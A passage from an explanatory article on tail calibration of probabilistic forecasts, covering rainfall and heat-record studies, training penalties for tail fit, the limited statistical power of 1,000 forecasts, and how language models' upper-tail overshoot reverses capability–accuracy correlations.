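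Allen and colleagues applied the check to 81,548 one-day rainfall forecasts for 112 European weather stations. They corrected the forecasts of a physics-based model with two statistical methods, one based on a logistic distribution and the other on a generalized extreme value distribution. The logistic version's CRPS was about 1% better, so a forecaster who looked only at that score would have chosen it. But its tail was much too light. For rainfall above 10 and 15 millimetres, tests of both parts of tail calibration rejected it with p-values of practically zero.

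The extreme value version did much better but was not perfect. At thresholds of 5, 10 and 15 millimetres, its p-values were 0.00, 0.01 and 0.83 for severity and 0.59, 0.13 and 0.04 for occurrence. These tests assume independent outcomes, but nearby stations often get heavy rain on the same day, so the smallest p-values probably overstate the evidence against this version.

### Heat records and AI weather models

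Tail calibration has also changed how AI and physics-based weather models compare on record-breaking events, which matters for extrapolation. Engelke and colleagues cited evidence that physics-based models handle these events better, but that evidence came from point forecasts. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* that those comparisons were unfair. An AI model trained on squared error forecasts the mean of the possible temperatures, which smooths out extremes. The physics-based forecast was a single simulation of the weather, which can reach extremes. Scoring only record-breaking days therefore favoured the physics-based forecast, for the same reason it favours the alarmist.

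They instead compared full distributions for every land area in 2022 and defined a record as a temperature above the local 1979–2017 maximum for that month and time of day. The results below are for forecasts 72 hours ahead, except for the last column, which gives the range over several lead times.

| Forecast | Occurrence ratio for heat records | Records above every simulated outcome |
|---|---|---|
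| Physics-based | 1.48 | 39–45% |
| Physics-based with statistical correction | 0.72 | 9–16% |
| WeatherNext 2 (AI) | 0.97 | 9–17% |

The corrected physics forecast missed as few records as the AI model, but only because it predicted too many, as its occurrence ratio shows. The AI model also had a 24% better Brier score for records than the uncorrected physics forecast. The study covers one variable in one year, but it removes much of the support for the claim that models trained only on past data can't forecast records.

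### Training models for tail calibration

Since the CRPS barely penalises tail errors, the calibration of a model's tail can depend on chance when the model is trained on it. In *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models*, Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues (2025) trained 100 neural networks to forecast wind speeds at 124 UK weather stations. The networks differed only in the randomness of training and had nearly the same CRPS and PIT histograms. For winds above 12.5 metres per second, roughly the top 2.5%, some were fairly well calibrated and others were badly miscalibrated.

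To control this, they added a penalty to the training loss. One version penalised tail miscalibration itself, measured as the average gap between the observed and ideal curves in the tail calibration check. The other used the threshold-weighted CRPS as the penalty.

| Reduction in tail miscalibration | Direct penalty | Threshold-weighted CRPS |
|---|---|---|
| Simple model with a fixed family | 65% | 45% |
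| Neural network with a fixed family | 2% | 49% |
| Neural network with a free shape | 57% | 49% |

For the simple model, the direct penalty made overall miscalibration 187% worse and the CRPS 4.8% worse. The first percentage is large partly because the model's overall calibration was good to begin with, and the improvement in the tail was larger in absolute terms. Still, the weighted score looks like the better choice. Its benefit was similar for all three models, and for the simple one it worsened overall miscalibration by only 14% and the CRPS by 0.1%.

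A fixed family of distributions can't match the true distribution everywhere, so improving its fit in the tail usually worsens its fit in the middle. That is acceptable for a developer who only uses the probability of exceeding a high threshold, but not for one who also uses the median.

### How little 1,000 forecasts can show

In these weather studies, hundreds or thousands of outcomes exceeded the thresholds. Forecasters of AI systems rarely have that many forecasts in total. Suppose a developer has 1,000 independent forecasts, each with a level that the outcome should exceed with a probability of 1 in 1,000. If the outcomes really exceed it 3 times in 1,000, the chance of seeing one exceedance or none is

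$$0.997^{1000}+1000\times0.003\times0.997^{999}\approx20\%.$$

Correct forecasts would produce one exceedance on average, so a fifth of the time the record contains no evidence that the risk is three times as high as stated.

Two or three exceedances wouldn't show that the forecasts are wrong either, because three or more occur 8% of the time even when the forecasts are correct. A test that wrongly rejects correct forecasts at most 5% of the time needs at least four exceedances to reject.

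| Forecasts | Exceedances needed to reject | Chance of rejection if the true risk is double | If it is triple |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4 | 14% | 35% |
| 5,000 | 10 | 54% | 93% |
| 10,000 | 16 | 84% | 99.8% |

Forecasts that exaggerate the risk are even harder to detect. Even correct forecasts have a 37% chance of producing no exceedance in 1,000 cases, so by the rule of three it takes about 3,000 cases without one to show that the stated risk is too high. Checking severity also requires several exceedances, because each gives only one excess PIT value.

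A developer can test a lower quantile, such as 0.95, instead of the 0.999 quantile. If outcomes exceed the 0.95 quantile three times as often as they should, 1,000 forecasts will show about 150 exceedances instead of 50, a difference that is easy to detect. Passing that test supports the 0.999 quantile only if the tail has the assumed shape between the two quantiles, so the check relies on the same assumption as the forecast.

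### Language models as forecasters of distributions

The choice of score can determine whether AI systems appear to be getting better or worse at forecasting. Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, asked 28 language models to forecast quantities such as treasury and territory in simulated strategy games. The models read a report on the state of a game and gave five quantiles, from 0.1 to 0.9, for the later values of these quantities. The researchers correlated the models' average scores with their ranks on an index of general capability. A positive correlation means more capable models forecast better.

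The correlation for the CRPS was +0.67 at the shortest horizon and −0.42 at the longest, with a 95% interval from −0.72 to −0.02. For yes-or-no questions about the same games, scored with the Brier score, the correlation was +0.45. The format of the questions doesn't explain the reversal, because it also appeared when Merrill and colleagues scored the same quantile forecasts in both ways. For the four quantities that often declined, a Brier score with the median outcome as the threshold gave a correlation of +0.50, compared with −0.51 for the CRPS.

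They attribute the reversal to fast growth that may suddenly end. To test this, they simulated 50 epidemics in which a public-health measure eventually slowed the spread. They gave the models the first 60 days of rising case numbers, without saying what the numbers represented. The correlation for the CRPS was −0.62. In a control with linear growth and similar sudden drops, it was +0.61. They describe the control's correlation as null in one of the paper's appendices, but under either result, more capable models did no worse on linear series.

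The error was in the upper tail. In the games, the correlation for the pinball loss at the 0.9 quantile fell from +0.78 at the shortest horizon to −0.57 at the longest, but it hardly changed at the 0.1 quantile. More capable models extended the growth further and raised their upper quantiles, which were far above the outcome when growth stopped.

On average, the models gave high outcomes too little probability. Only 61% of game outcomes fell below their stated 0.9 quantile, when 90% should have, though more capable models came closer to 90%. Their higher upper quantiles helped when the outcome was very high, but overshot by more in the more common cases where it stayed near the median, and the penalties for overshooting dominated the average CRPS. In one test on past data, Claude Opus 4.6 noted that currency reform might stop Brazil's hyperinflation in the late 1980s, then gave medians about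 seven million times too high.

Whether the more capable models are worse forecasters therefore depends on how the forecast is used. They were generally better for decisions that depend on whether the outcome exceeds one realistic threshold. For estimating an expected loss, a forecast whose tail extends millions of times too far is useless, even if it gives good probabilities of exceeding ordinary thresholds.

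The real-world evidence varies in strength. The correlations were −0.54 for Covid-19 cases, −0.67 for US house prices before the crash and −0.59 for episodes of hyperinflation. However, the researchers chose these series because their growth had ended, which favours cautious forecasts just as the forecaster's dilemma favours alarmist ones. A test on measles avoids most of this problem because it used all 1,339 suitable seasons in US states and territories between 1928 and 1962. The correlation there was −0.41 at 20 weeks, with an interval from −0.69 to −0.03, but it weakened to about −0.2 when the three Mistral models were excluded. There was no reversal for influenza, where growth was less explosive.

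Identifying the data for the models helped in some cases. Naming the country and start date changed the correlation for Covid-19 from −0.49 to +0.39. The correlation for house prices rose by 0.86, from negative to positive, and those for measles and the simulated epidemics rose by 0.36 and 0.24. It didn't change for hyperinflation, where the models failed to forecast the end of the growth despite having information that such growth usually ends. Four of them correctly identified the crisis in 46 of 48 direct questions about these episodes.

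Measures of AI progress such as METR's time horizon have grown exponentially and could slow down, the same features that caused trouble in these tests. Researchers already use language models for forecasts about AI. Murray and colleagues, for example, used them to simulate experts on cyberattacks. The newest model in Merrill and colleagues' tests dates from early 2026, and later models may do better. Anyone who uses a language model to forecast a distribution should test it on series that stopped growing as well as series that kept growing, with a score that covers the upper tail.
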